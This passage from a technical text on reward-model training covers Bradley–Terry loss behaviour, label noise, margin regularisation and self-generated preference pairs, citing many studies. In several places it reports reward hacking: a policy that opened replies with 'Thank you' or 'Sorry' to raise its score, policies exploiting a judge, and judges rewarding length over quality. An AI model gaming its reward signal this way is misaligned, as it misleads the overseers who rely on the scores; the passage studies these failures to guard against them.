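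The other consequence is that a wrong label pushes hardest on pairs the judge already ranks correctly. Suppose the judge scores the better response 4 points above the worse one. With a correct label, the push is 0.018. Reversing the label makes the margin −4 and the push 0.982, so one wrong label cancels about 55 correct ones on similar pairs. Labels from the judge's own current scores never produce this conflict, because they always match its ranking, whether that ranking is right or wrong.

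### The distance between the two responses

The size of a step also depends on ∇J(x, y⁺) − ∇J(x, y⁻). The last layer is linear, J(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b, so the gradient of a score with respect to w is h(x, y), and the difference is h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻). The loss gradient for this layer therefore has length σ(−m)·D, where D is the distance between the network's representations of the two responses. At the same margin m, a pair with twice the distance has a gradient twice as long.

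Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, extended this result to the rest of the network. They assumed that responses with similar representations also react similarly to a change in the parameters, with a constant L limiting how much the reactions can differ. The gradient for the whole judge is then at most

σ(−m) · D · √(1 + L²‖w‖²),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This upper limit guarantees weak updates for close pairs, but it does not guarantee strong ones for distant pairs, so the researchers also took measurements. In a judge built on Gemma 2B, the correlation between D and the length of the full gradient difference was 0.93. In one built on Llama 3.2 3B it was 0.68 at the start and 0.93 after some training. Among pairs with nearly equal margins, the gradient grew with distance.

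They found the smallest distances and the weakest gradients in the reasoning category of RewardBench, a collection of labelled pairs for testing judges. Many of its pairs are programs that differ by a single mistake. In one pair, both programs look for the largest prime factor of a number n, but the rejected program checks whether n is prime instead of checking the candidate factor, a difference of one character.

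The NormBT correction multiplies each pair's loss by D̄/D, where D is the pair's distance and D̄ is a running average of these distances. A pair at half the average distance therefore counts double. After each batch, the new D̄ is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the batch's average. The running average is needed because the typical distance drifts during training. Without it, the Gemma judge scored 67.8 on RewardBench, well below its score with the plain loss.

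The researchers compared the two losses on two base models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. The figures are percentages of RewardBench pairs ranked correctly.

| Base model and training data | Overall, plain loss | Overall, NormBT | Reasoning, plain loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
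| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

Five repeated runs on 40,000 pairs gave similar gains of 5.2 ± 2.1 points on reasoning and 1.5 ± 0.6 points overall. In a best-of-N test with up to 402 responses per prompt, a larger reward model also gave higher scores to the responses NormBT picked.

The gain on reasoning may overstate how much the judge improved. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) warns that the chosen answers to RewardBench's maths problems appear in a box, while the rejected ones follow the heading "# Answer". A judge can learn that difference without checking the maths. RM-Bench is a harder test that includes good responses altered to contain errors as small as one word. NormBT raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 57.9% to 59.0% overall and from 54.0% to 55.8% on maths, but made no difference on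 code.

NormBT also removes only part of the bias. It equalises the lengths of the gradients, but the change in the margin still depends on distance. In the last layer, a step widens the margin m by η·σ(−m)·D² under the plain loss and by η·σ(−m)·D·D̄ under NormBT, where D is the pair's distance and D̄ is the average distance. Among pairs with the same margin, the margin of a pair at half the average distance moves a quarter as much as that of a pair at the average distance under the plain loss, and half as much under NormBT.

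### Near-duplicates among self-generated pairs

Self-generated pairs are especially prone to this bias because the same model often writes both responses, which tend to resemble each other. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3.1 8B as it wrote and ranked its own responses through several rounds of DPO. The representations of the chosen and rejected responses grew steadily more alike, and the gap between their GPT-4o-mini quality scores shrank to a ninth of its original size. The researchers also proved that DPO's gradient has an upper limit proportional to the distance between the representations.

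They then drew some rejected responses from the initial model and some chosen ones from a further-trained version. This raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, from 19.7% to 29.4%. Greater distance may not fully explain the gain, because the change also widened the quality gap between the two responses, which probably made the labels more accurate.

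Xie and colleagues give two reasons why the distance between paired responses can be small. The responses may be near-duplicates of similar quality, or they may differ in a way that matters but that the network does not yet represent well. NormBT helps with the second kind of pair but amplifies noise from the first. Their datasets contained mostly the second kind, because people had labelled or curated most of the pairs and the researchers had removed those with identical ratings. An automatic procedure may label thousands of near-duplicates almost at random, and the plain loss limits the damage by giving them weak updates. Developers should therefore measure label accuracy among close pairs before giving those pairs more weight.

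### Why noise-free labels have no finite best fit

Suppose a judge ranks three pairs correctly, with margins of 0.5, 1 and 2. The losses are 0.474, 0.313 and 0.127, an average of 0.305. Multiplying all the judge's scores by 3 gives margins of 1.5, 3 and 6 and lowers the average loss to 0.084, although no ranking has changed. Multiplying the original scores by 10 lowers it to 0.002. Larger multipliers bring the loss closer to zero, but it never reaches zero, so no finite set of scores minimizes it.

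Any judge that ranks all its training pairs as labelled can lower its loss just by enlarging the weights of its last layer, which widens the margins. In practice, the margins stay finite because their growth slows. If similar pairs recur at every step and each step widens the margin m by c·σ(−m) for some small constant c, a margin that starts at zero takes about (m + e^m − 1)/c steps to reach m. With c = 0.1, it takes about 84 steps to reach a margin of 2, 576 to reach 4 and 4,100 to reach 6.

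Statisticians encountered the same problem in ranking competitors, where the model gives an unbeaten player infinite strength. In 1957 Ford showed that a finite solution exists exactly when, for every way of dividing the players into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates his theorem and confirms that the solution is then unique, once a convention fixes the overall level of the scores. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. The comparisons must link all the players, and in every pair that met, each must have beaten the other at least once.

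Preference data for judges fails Ford's condition, because most responses appear in only one pair and so have either won or lost every comparison. But a judge does not fit a separate strength for each response, so the relevant condition is the one for logistic regression. Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* connects Ford's result to that condition. Roughly, a linear judge has a finite best fit only if no choice of weights ranks every training pair as labelled. A large network can often rank all its training pairs as labelled, including those with wrong labels, and then it has no finite best fit.

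*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Bradley–Terry loss treats every recorded preference as 100% certain, a target that only an infinite margin can reach. Azar and colleagues criticised DPO in 2024 for the resulting tendency to overfit, and Kim, Seo and colleagues say the problem affects reward models too.

How far the policy moves from its starting point depends on the size of the judge's margins relative to β, the strength of the penalty for moving away. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(J/β), where J is the judge's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the starting policy writes two responses equally often, the judge's margin between them is 1, and β = 1, the best policy writes them in the ratio 73 to 27. Tripling all the scores changes the ratio to 95 to 5, the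 same effect as cutting β to a third. If the margin were infinite, the best policy would never write the lower-scoring response, whatever the value of β.

### The best margin when labels are noisy

Wrong labels can keep the best margin finite. Suppose a fraction q of the labels is correct and nothing in the texts reveals which ones are wrong. Let m now be the score of the better response minus that of the worse one, whatever the label. The average loss is

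−q·log σ(m) − (1 − q)·log σ(−m),

and its derivative is σ(m) − q. The derivative is zero when σ(m) = q, which gives

m = ln(q / (1 − q)).

The best margin is where the many small updates from correct labels balance the few large ones from wrong labels. It is 0.41 when 60% of labels are correct, 1.10 at 75%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. It is zero at 50% and negative below that, so the judge learns to score the worse response higher. In one type of pair that Chu and colleagues label by construction, the labels' agreement with an outside AI judge fell from 87.9% to about 66% over training, which would lower the best margin from 2.0 to 0.7.

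The formula fails if the judge can predict the errors. If a procedure wrongly favours long responses, the judge can learn to reward length, and its margins will widen in the wrong direction on the mislabelled pairs. The formula also fails if the judge memorises individual pairs, because it can fit each wrong label separately. In both cases the training loss keeps falling, so a low loss is not evidence that the labels were right.

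### Margin terms and scaled losses

Some datasets record a gap g that measures how much better the chosen response is, such as the difference between two ratings. A margin term subtracts g from m inside the loss, which becomes −log σ(m − g), and the push becomes σ(g − m). When m = 2, a gap of 2 raises the push from 0.12 to 0.50. The scaled loss, −g·log σ(m), instead multiplies the push by g. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a version with weights of 1, 3 and 10 for pairs whose quality levels are equal, adjacent or far apart.

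Neither change gives noise-free labels a finite best fit. The margin term also raises the best margin for noisy labels. If 90% of the labels are correct and every pair has a recorded gap of 2 in favour of the response marked chosen, even when the label is wrong, the best margin rises from 2.20 to 4.08. The scaled loss doesn't change the best margin for any group of pairs with the same gap and accuracy, but it gives clear preferences more influence than slight ones. This partly counteracts NormBT if clear preferences tend to involve more distant responses.

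The evidence for the margin term and the scaled loss is mixed. Xie and colleagues used rating gaps from Unified-Feedback and found that the margin term lowered RewardBench accuracy by about one point on both Gemma and Llama. The scaled loss raised it by 0.3 points on Gemma and lowered it by 0.4 on Llama. They suspect that the judges overfitted to noisy ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses the scaled loss because earlier work from the same project found it better than both the plain loss and a margin term. That project collects several human judgements of preference strength for each pair and discards pairs with large disagreements, so its gaps may be more reliable.

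Self-generated pairs often come without such ratings. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge of role-play dialogue without them, computing the gap from the judge's own language model instead. The gap is large when the chosen text is much easier for the model to predict than the rejected one. The judge outperformed a plain Bradley–Terry judge by 13% at ranking responses, but the full method also added training pairs from a large unlabelled pool, so the margin term may account for only part of the gain.

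### Label smoothing and soft targets

Label smoothing treats each label as if it had a small chance α of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − α)·log σ(m) − α·log σ(−m).

The smoothed loss has the same form as the average loss under label noise. If the labels are noise-free, the best margin is ln((1 − α)/α), or 2.20 when α is 0.1. The push on the margin is σ(−m) − α, which is negative above the best margin and so reduces it. If the labels are already noisy, smoothing narrows the margins further. With 90% accurate labels and α = 0.1, the best margin is 1.52 instead of 2.20.

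The limit has a drawback, because smoothing subtracts the same amount from every push, however close the two responses are. In tests by Xie and colleagues, smoothing with α = 0.1 lowered the Gemma judge's RewardBench accuracy from 72.3% to about 70%, and its reasoning score fell by 3 points. Smoothing combined with NormBT reached 73.5%, about the same as NormBT alone.

Smoothing is equivalent to adding a reversed copy of every pair with a small weight. Pseudo-counts similarly add imaginary results to the record used to estimate competitors' strengths. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) uses them to rank versions of a coding agent. Each new version meets at most ten others, so without them some versions would be unbeaten and have no finite strength.

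Soft targets replace the single α with a different probability for each pair. Kim and colleagues set the target to p = σ(γg), where g is the gap between two quality ratings and γ controls how fast certainty grows with the gap. The loss is −p·log σ(m) − (1 − p)·log σ(−m). It is lowest when the margin m equals γg, so the best margin is finite and grows with the strength of the preference. Kim and colleagues trained policies with DPO on GPT-4's ratings, then used the policies' implicit scores to judge RewardBench pairs. Compared with ordinary labels, soft targets raised accuracy from 59.4% to 62.3% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 73.0% to 75.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

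### Score penalties and Bayesian variants

Another way to limit the margins is to penalise the size of the scores. With a penalty of λ(J(x, y⁺)² + J(x, y⁻)²), the best margin m for a noise-free label satisfies σ(−m) = λm, so m is about 3.4 when λ = 0.01. A penalty of λ(J(x, y⁺) + J(x, y⁻))² pulls the average of the two scores towards zero but doesn't limit the margin, because the penalty is zero even when the scores are 50 and −50.

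In 2025, Hong, Lee and colleagues proposed a related penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in each batch towards zero. When Xie and colleagues added it to the plain loss, overall accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 72.2% and 72.3%, and accuracy on reasoning fell by one percentage point.

Bayesian variants achieve a similar effect with a prior, the distribution assumed before any labels are observed. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a judge that returns two numbers for each response, a utility and a confidence. The numbers for a pair of responses define a Beta distribution over the probability that one is preferred to the other. Its mean is σ of the difference in utility, the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and higher confidence makes the distribution narrower. The loss is lower when the recorded preference has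 a higher probability, and it includes a penalty of λ times the Beta distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform prior, under which every preference probability is equally likely.

The researchers proved that this loss has a single finite minimum for each pair. With the uniform prior, the average probability at that minimum is (1 + 1/λ)/(2 + 1/λ), which corresponds to a utility margin of ln(1 + 1/λ). For λ = 0.1, the probability is 92% and the margin is 2.40, about the same as with label smoothing at α = 0.083. The proof assumes that the outputs for each pair can vary independently, which is only approximately true of a network with shared parameters.

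Their judge also reads example preferences in its prompt, so it can adapt to a new standard without further training. To measure calibration, the researchers reversed some of the examples and checked whether the judge's choices changed in proportion. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry judge trained with examples in the same way and 0.25 for the Beta version without the penalty. A fixed penalty reduced the error to 0.14, and a penalty that weakened as the number of examples grew reduced it to 0.10. The improvement therefore came from the penalty and not from the Beta distribution alone.

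### Losses robust to flipped labels

Smoothing hardly weakens the push from a wrong label on a pair that the judge ranks correctly by a wide margin. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models label errors explicitly. It assumes that annotators' true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that a label then flips with probability ε, so the recorded preference has probability (1 − ε)·σ(m) + ε·σ(−m). The paper's loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. It compares this loss with label smoothing and with an unbiased correction, whose average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. The table gives the push under each loss when α and ε are both 0.1.

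| Margin | Plain loss | Label smoothing | Unbiased correction | Flip model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Only the flip model's push fades when the judge scores the rejected response far above the preferred one. Wrong labels then have little effect on a good judge, but correct labels also do little to fix a bad judge's confident mistakes, because in both cases the score gap is large and contradicts the label. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by estimating a separate ε for each pair from the responses' lengths, how predictable the texts are, and their scores. They first train the main model for a while so that the estimates don't depend on an untrained model's outputs.

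Making the loss robust to label flips does not limit the margins. If ε matches the actual error rate and one response in each pair is always truly better, the flip model accounts for every wrong label as a random flip, so the best margin is again infinite. Under the plain loss, the best margin on the same noisy labels would be finite, at ln(q/(1 − q)).

### Few steps at a low learning rate

Developers can also keep the loss unchanged and stop training before the margins get too wide. Xie and colleagues trained on each pair once, which takes about 312 steps for 80,000 pairs in batches of 256. Chu and colleagues update their judge for only eight steps per round. Stopping early also helps against wrong labels because, according to research that Xu and colleagues cite, neural networks tend to learn general patterns before fitting individual errors.

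The drawback is that close pairs have had less time to separate. In the earlier example with c = 0.1, the margin is about 3.4 after 312 steps. If the two responses are half as far apart, c falls to a quarter, and the margin after the same number of steps is 1.9. Lowering the learning rate reduces c in the same proportion for every pair, so it slows the growth of the widest margins without helping close pairs catch up.

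## Labelling pairs by how the responses were produced

A training loop without human labellers needs labels that add information beyond the judge's current rankings. One option is to produce the two responses in each pair by different methods and label the response from the method expected to work better as preferred. These labels do not depend on how anyone reads the responses, but they are only as reliable as the assumption that one method gives better results than the other.

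### Contrasting prompts

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, built such pairs with LLaMA, an early open language model not trained to follow instructions. They took about 40,000 conversations for each task, cut each one off where the assistant should reply, and made two copies. They added a note in brackets to each copy, requesting a helpful response in one and an unhelpful response in the other. To sharpen the contrast, they put the opposite note on the assistant's earlier turns. LLaMA completed both copies, and the researchers paired the two replies with the original conversation, labelling the reply to the "helpful" note as chosen. They then trained a judge on the difference between its scores for the two replies, as in the Bradley–Terry loss, and used the judge to train a policy.

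The usual alternative was to have LLaMA write two replies to the same prompt and then pick the better one. The table compares the two methods. The labels were checked with a separate judge trained on human preferences, and the finished judges were tested on 2,000 pairs labelled by people.

| Task and size of the model that made the pairs | Correct labels, model's verdict | Correct labels, contrasting prompts | Judge's accuracy, model's verdict | Judge's accuracy, contrasting prompts |
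|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7 billion | 44% | 54% | 35.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness, 30 billion | 46% | 60% | 45.7% | 55.9% |
| Helpfulness, 7 billion | 56% | 68% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Helpfulness, 30 billion | 66% | 74% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

Contrasting prompts gave better labels in every row, though on harmlessness the resulting judges were only slightly better than a coin toss.

The researchers also kept the contrasting replies but asked LLaMA to relabel them. When the 7-billion-parameter model did the relabelling, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels to the one trained on the new labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the task. With the 30-billion-parameter model, it did so in 36% to 55%. The smaller model could write a bad reply on request but often could not recognise one afterwards, a problem the larger model mostly did not have. Current models are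 far stronger than either, so the case for leaving such labels unchecked is weaker than it was in 2023.

A reply written under a special prompt may also differ from anything the policy would normally write. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) gave this as a reason why their judges improved more with pairs that a judge picked from the policy's own responses than with RLCD's pairs.

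### Answers to an altered instruction

A model asked to write a bad answer often writes an obviously bad one. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, avoided this by having the model write a good answer to a different question. They selected 20,582 reasoning instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The open model Mixtral answered each instruction, and this became the chosen response. Mixtral then wrote a closely related instruction with a different meaning. If the original asked for the average of some numbers, for example, the new one might ask for the median. Mixtral answered the new instruction as well as it could, and that answer became the rejected response to the original.

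The judge in "Self-Taught Evaluators" was Llama 3 70B Instruct, which read both responses, wrote out its reasoning and named a winner. For each pair, the researchers sampled 15 verdicts and kept one that agreed with the label, or dropped the pair if none did. They fine-tuned the model to reproduce the kept verdicts instead of using the Bradley–Terry loss, then used the improved judge to write verdicts for the next round.

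Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same procedure with human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset peaked at 87.0%. The gains were smaller on other tests. Accuracy on HelpSteer2's validation pairs rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and agreement with human ratings of conversations in MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%.

After one round of training, the judge scored 80.7% when the researchers asked directly for a bad answer and 83.8% when they altered the instructions instead. An answer to the wrong question can be fluent, well organised and correct in its own terms, so the judge has to compare it with the prompt to find the fault.

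### Planted errors and majority answers

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge answers to questions about images. They took 100,000 questions from an existing dataset and used Llama 3.2 11B Vision to write the responses, make some of them worse and judge the results.

For open-ended tasks such as captions, the model wrote two responses. The researchers kept one as the chosen response and told the model to add errors to the other, for instance by changing numbers, colours or positions, while preserving its style, structure and length. This does not work well for multiple-choice or numerical questions, because a changed final answer may be too easy to reject. For those questions, they sampled 16 answers, chose the most common one if at least five agreed, and paired it with a different answer drawn at random from the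 rest. Both answers then come from the model's normal attempts at the question. This method assumes that the most common answer is correct, so when the model is consistently wrong, its usual mistake becomes the chosen answer.

This judge also wrote out verdicts and learned from them by ordinary fine-tuning instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers showed it every pair in both orders and kept only the pairs it judged correctly both times. The share of pairs they kept grew from 19% in the first round to 43% by the fourth.

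After four rounds, accuracy rose from 38.3% to 53.8% on VL-RewardBench and from 49.9% to 53.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. Both scores are modest for a choice between two responses, and GPT-4o reached 62.4% and 71.3%. The researchers stopped when scores on these same benchmarks levelled off, which may slightly inflate the results. The gains also matched the kinds of error in the training pairs. Accuracy at spotting descriptions of things not in the image rose from 30.4% to 51.4%, but accuracy on safety barely changed, from 31.7% to 32.9%, and none of the pairs dealt with harmful content.

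Lin and colleagues found that judges trained on pairs chosen by majority answer outperformed judges trained on pairs chosen with the datasets' answer keys, by 8.6% on reasoning and 9.5% on questions about images. This was partly because more majority pairs passed the check in both orders, but a smaller advantage remained when the researchers equalised the amount of data. They suspect that a judge can pick the correct answer for bad reasons, such as style, and then learn from its own bad reasoning.

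### The policy before and after an update

If training improves a policy, its new responses should be better than its old ones. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, turned this into a source of labels for a judge trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. One cycle has four steps:

1. The policy, Llama 3 8B Instruct, writes several responses to each prompt, and the current judge scores them.
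2. The policy trains on the resulting pairs with DPO.
3. The old and new versions of the policy both answer a fresh set of prompts, and the new version's answer becomes the chosen response.
4. The judge trains on these pairs, and the next cycle begins with the updated judge.

The judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 85.8% after one update and 87.0% after two. All of the average gain came from the reasoning category, which rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, while changes in the other three categories cancelled out. Part of the gain may not reflect better judgement, because the reasoning category includes maths questions where the format of the answers can reveal which one is correct.

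The policies provide better evidence. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for repeated DPO under a frozen judge. The updated judge also helped another model, Mistral 7B, which reached 46.8% after one round of DPO with the updated judge and 42.0% with the original.

Shi and colleagues obtained these results by mixing before-and-after pairs with pairs labelled by the original judge. Using either kind alone gave a weaker policy. Removing the before-and-after pairs lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 6.3 points, and removing the pairs labelled by the original judge made the updated judge slightly less accurate, perhaps because it lost some of what it had learned earlier.

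The labels also depend on the judge, because the new policy was trained to do better by that judge's standards. If the policy has learned to get high scores for poor responses, step 3 marks those responses as chosen and step 4 trains the judge to score them even higher. The researchers save several checkpoints of the policy, keep the one that beats the old policy most often, and stop if its win rate is below 60%. But the old judge decides which response wins, so this check can detect when the policy has stopped improving by that judge's standards, but not when it has learned to exploit the judge.

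### Recognising the source instead of the quality

In all these recipes, the source of a response determines its label. The reply to the positive note is always chosen, and the caption with planted errors is always rejected. A judge that can tell the sources apart can therefore predict every label, including the wrong ones, without assessing quality.

Suppose a recipe produces 1,000 pairs. The chosen response is truly better in 700 of them and worse in 300, but it is longer in all 1,000. Let q be +1 if the chosen response is better and −1 if it is worse, and let ℓ be +1 if it is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The judge's margin is

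m = a·q + b·ℓ,

where a and b are the weights that it gives to quality and length.

With b = 0, the judge uses only quality, and the wrong labels act as ordinary noise. The average loss is then lowest at a = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, where it is 0.61. This judge ranks every pair correctly, so its rankings differ from the 300 wrong labels.

With a = 0, the judge uses only length, and its margin is b on every pair. The loss is log(1 + e^(−b)), which is 0.049 for b = 3 and 0.007 for b = 5, and approaches zero as b grows. This judge agrees with every label but ranks 300 pairs wrongly.

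If training can adjust both weights, the length weight b grows faster than the quality weight a from the start. When both are zero, the push is 0.5 on every pair. Correct labels raise a and wrong labels lower it, so a grows in proportion to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while b grows in proportion to 1. As training continues, a levels off at ½·ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.42, but b keeps growing. The finished judge still picks the better of two equally long responses, but when the lengths differ, it always picks the longer one. If length is unrelated to quality in the policy's own responses, that choice is right half the time.

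Testing the judge on new pairs made the same way would not reveal the problem, because the judge would agree with all of those labels too. Neither label smoothing nor a loss designed for randomly flipped labels would help, because the judge can predict every label from length.

Real cues are less clear-cut, but using them still lowers the judge's loss. Pukdee and colleagues' analysis of good and bad generators implies that the judge uses response quality only to the extent that it helps identify the generator.

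Yang and colleagues met the problem in early trials. Their positive notes for harmlessness originally mentioned politeness, and the policy quickly learned to start most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry" to raise its score, so they removed many of those mentions. Even in the final version, policies trained with RLCD on the 7-billion-parameter model's pairs wrote helpfulness replies of 118 tokens on average, compared with 79 for the untrained model and 35 for the policy trained on pairs LLaMA labelled itself. Longer answers are often more helpful, and the experiment cannot show whether the extra length reflects this or a shortcut.

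Planted errors can also be recognizable from their wording. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the original caption describes glass buildings that reflect the afternoon sunlight, and the altered one describes brick buildings that absorb the evening moonlight. A judge could reject the altered caption for its odd English, without using the picture.

### Defences against the shortcut

The most direct defence is to make the two responses in a pair look alike. Yang and colleagues recommend prompts that differ in as few words as possible and consider this more important than a strong contrast. For code, *RightDiff* (2026) uses a dataset of programs with deliberately inserted bugs, from which its developers removed giveaways such as comments about the errors. *Self-Taught Evaluators* provides the best evidence among these recipes that a well-written rejected response helps. Altering the instructions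 gave 83.8%, against 80.7% for requesting bad answers. This evidence is indirect because the two kinds of response differ in more than appearance.

Developers can also correct for appearance during training. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) measures each response's length, the variety of its vocabulary and how much it flatters the user, and penalizes the judge for relying on these features. This only works for cues that somebody has thought of. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) instead edit responses without changing their meaning, measure how much the margin changes, and give pairs with large changes less weight in the Bradley–Terry loss. Both papers report more robust judges. However, reweighting works only if some pairs lack the shortcut. In the 1,000-pair example, the chosen response is always longer, so a judge trained on any subset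 could still rely on length.

Another approach is to make the same kind of response the chosen one in some pairs and the rejected one in others. Chu and colleagues do this with their policy's direct answers, which are chosen over another model's answers and rejected in favour of answers assembled from solved subtasks. A judge cannot predict both sets of labels just by recognising direct answers. It could still use any cue that increases from the worst source to the best, such as length if the assembled answers are longest and the other model's are shortest.

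The balance does not have to be perfect. Suppose again that 70% of the labels are right, but the chosen side is longer in only some of the pairs, regardless of whether the label is right. The best weights are then finite:

| Pairs in which the chosen side is longer | Weight on quality, a | Weight on length, b |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.85 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0.42 | grows without limit |

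When length and quality favour different responses, the judge follows length if length predicts the label more often than quality does, which here means in more than 70% of pairs. Better labels raise this threshold, so the pairs can be more imbalanced in length before the judge puts length ahead of quality.

When the rejected answers come from altered instructions, developers could balance the chosen and rejected answers almost completely. Each rejected answer is a good answer to its altered instruction, so developers could add a second pair under that instruction with the two answers swapped. Every answer would then be chosen once and rejected once, and a judge that ignored the prompt would be right exactly half the time.

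Filtering can remove wrong labels but not the shortcut. If a check removed 200 of the 300 wrong pairs in the example, label accuracy would rise from 70% to 87.5%, but the chosen response would still always be the longer one. The check also needs to be independent of the judge, and often it isn't. *Self-Taught Evaluators* and *Self-Improving VLM Judges* both use the judge's own verdicts. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) objects that contrasting prompts do not guarantee a better answer, but checks the pairs with the same model that wrote them. Such a check removes the pairs the judge gets wrong, including those it could have learned the most from.

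Shi and colleagues tested this trade-off with a filter that drops a pair only if the old judge scores the rejected response higher by more than one standard deviation of its scores. Pairs on which the judge disagrees slightly with the label are kept. They compared this filter with keeping only the pairs on which the judge strongly agrees with the label, and with letting the judge relabel every pair. Both alternatives produced judges that scored slightly higher on RewardBench, but the resulting policies did worse on AlpacaEval 2.0. The researchers conclude that the mild disagreements contain corrections the old judge could not have supplied itself.

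The last defence is to remove pairs that have become too easy. *RightDiff*, which trains a judge that writes out its verdicts, had the judge evaluate each pair eight times and used only the pairs it got right two to six times for reinforcement learning. This removes easy pairs and many that are probably mislabelled. It also gives early warning of a shortcut. If the judge suddenly gets nearly every pair right all eight times, it may have found a cue that works everywhere. No experiment here isolates the effect of this selection.

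### How large a gap to aim for

Yang and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to analyse the trade-off between accurate labels and instructive pairs. They assumed that the quality of a language model's responses to a prompt is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Contrasting prompts separate the average quality of the two sides by δ, and the response from the side with the higher average is always labelled as chosen. This label is correct with probability Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For comparison, they considered a language model that reads two responses to the same prompt and estimates the quality of each with a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. In the table, a pair is close if the two qualities differ by at most 0.2.

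| How the label arises | Correct labels | Share of close pairs | Correct labels among close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy reader, same prompt | 75% | 11% | 52.8% |
| Contrasting prompts, δ = 1 | 76% | 9% | 52.5% |
| Contrasting prompts, δ = 3 | 98% | 1% | 57.4% |

With a gap of 3, labels are more accurate even for close pairs, but hardly any close pairs remain. RLCD's measured label accuracies of 54% to 74% correspond to gaps of only 0.1 to 0.9, so LLaMA's good and bad replies overlapped heavily. A stronger model follows such notes more closely and varies less from sample to sample, so the same wording produces a larger gap. The researchers therefore suggest weaker wording for larger models.

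The Bradley–Terry model measures quality on a single scale, but two pairs with the same quality gap can teach a judge very different things. A caption with several planted errors may be about as bad as one with a single subtle mistake that the policy made itself, but a judge trained on the first may never learn to notice the second. Lin and colleagues planted substantial errors, and their results show limited transfer. The judge's accuracy at assessing correctness rose from 54% to 64% on one set of human-rated responses but fell from 58% to 52% on another with a wider range of images. Pairing a majority answer with a less common one, or pairing responses from successive versions of the policy, avoids this mismatch between planted errors and the policy's own.

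Those realistic pairs have the opposite problem, since the gap can shrink until the labels are nearly random. Shi and colleagues ran four smaller policy updates to see when this happens. In the first three, the new policy beat the old one on 63.5%, 67.3% and 65.1% of prompts, according to the judge, and its AlpacaEval 2.0 results kept improving. In the fourth, it won on only 57.7%, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 44.9% to 40.3%. The 60% threshold would have stopped training before that update took effect. However, the researchers chose the threshold knowing the first round's win rate, and they tested it only on this run.

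To choose the gap between the two responses, developers can have people, or a model from outside the loop, judge a few hundred pairs at several gap sizes. They can then use the smallest gap at which the labels based on how the responses were produced are still accurate enough. They should repeat the check as the policy improves, because a prompt or error type that once produced a moderate gap may later produce a trivial one.

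## Labelling pairs with the judge's own scores

Labelling by construction requires two ways of producing a response, one reliably better than the other. Labelling with a judge's scores works for any two responses to any prompt and requires only running the judge. However, these labels just repeat the judge's current ranking.

### What a judge can learn from its own labels

Let m be the judge's score for response y₁ minus its score for response y₂, and let t be a soft target, the probability that y₁ is better. If the software treats t as a fixed number, the derivative of the loss with respect to m is σ(m) − t. When t is the judge's own current probability, σ(m), this derivative is zero. The gradient for every parameter is then zero too, so training changes nothing. If the target instead changes along with the parameters, the loss is lowest when the judge is certain, and training widens any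 existing margin.

Sampling a definite label from the judge's probabilities does not help either. The label favours y₁ with probability σ(m), which pushes m up with strength σ(−m), and favours y₂ with probability σ(−m), which pushes m down with strength σ(m). These pushes cancel on average, so the scores drift at random.

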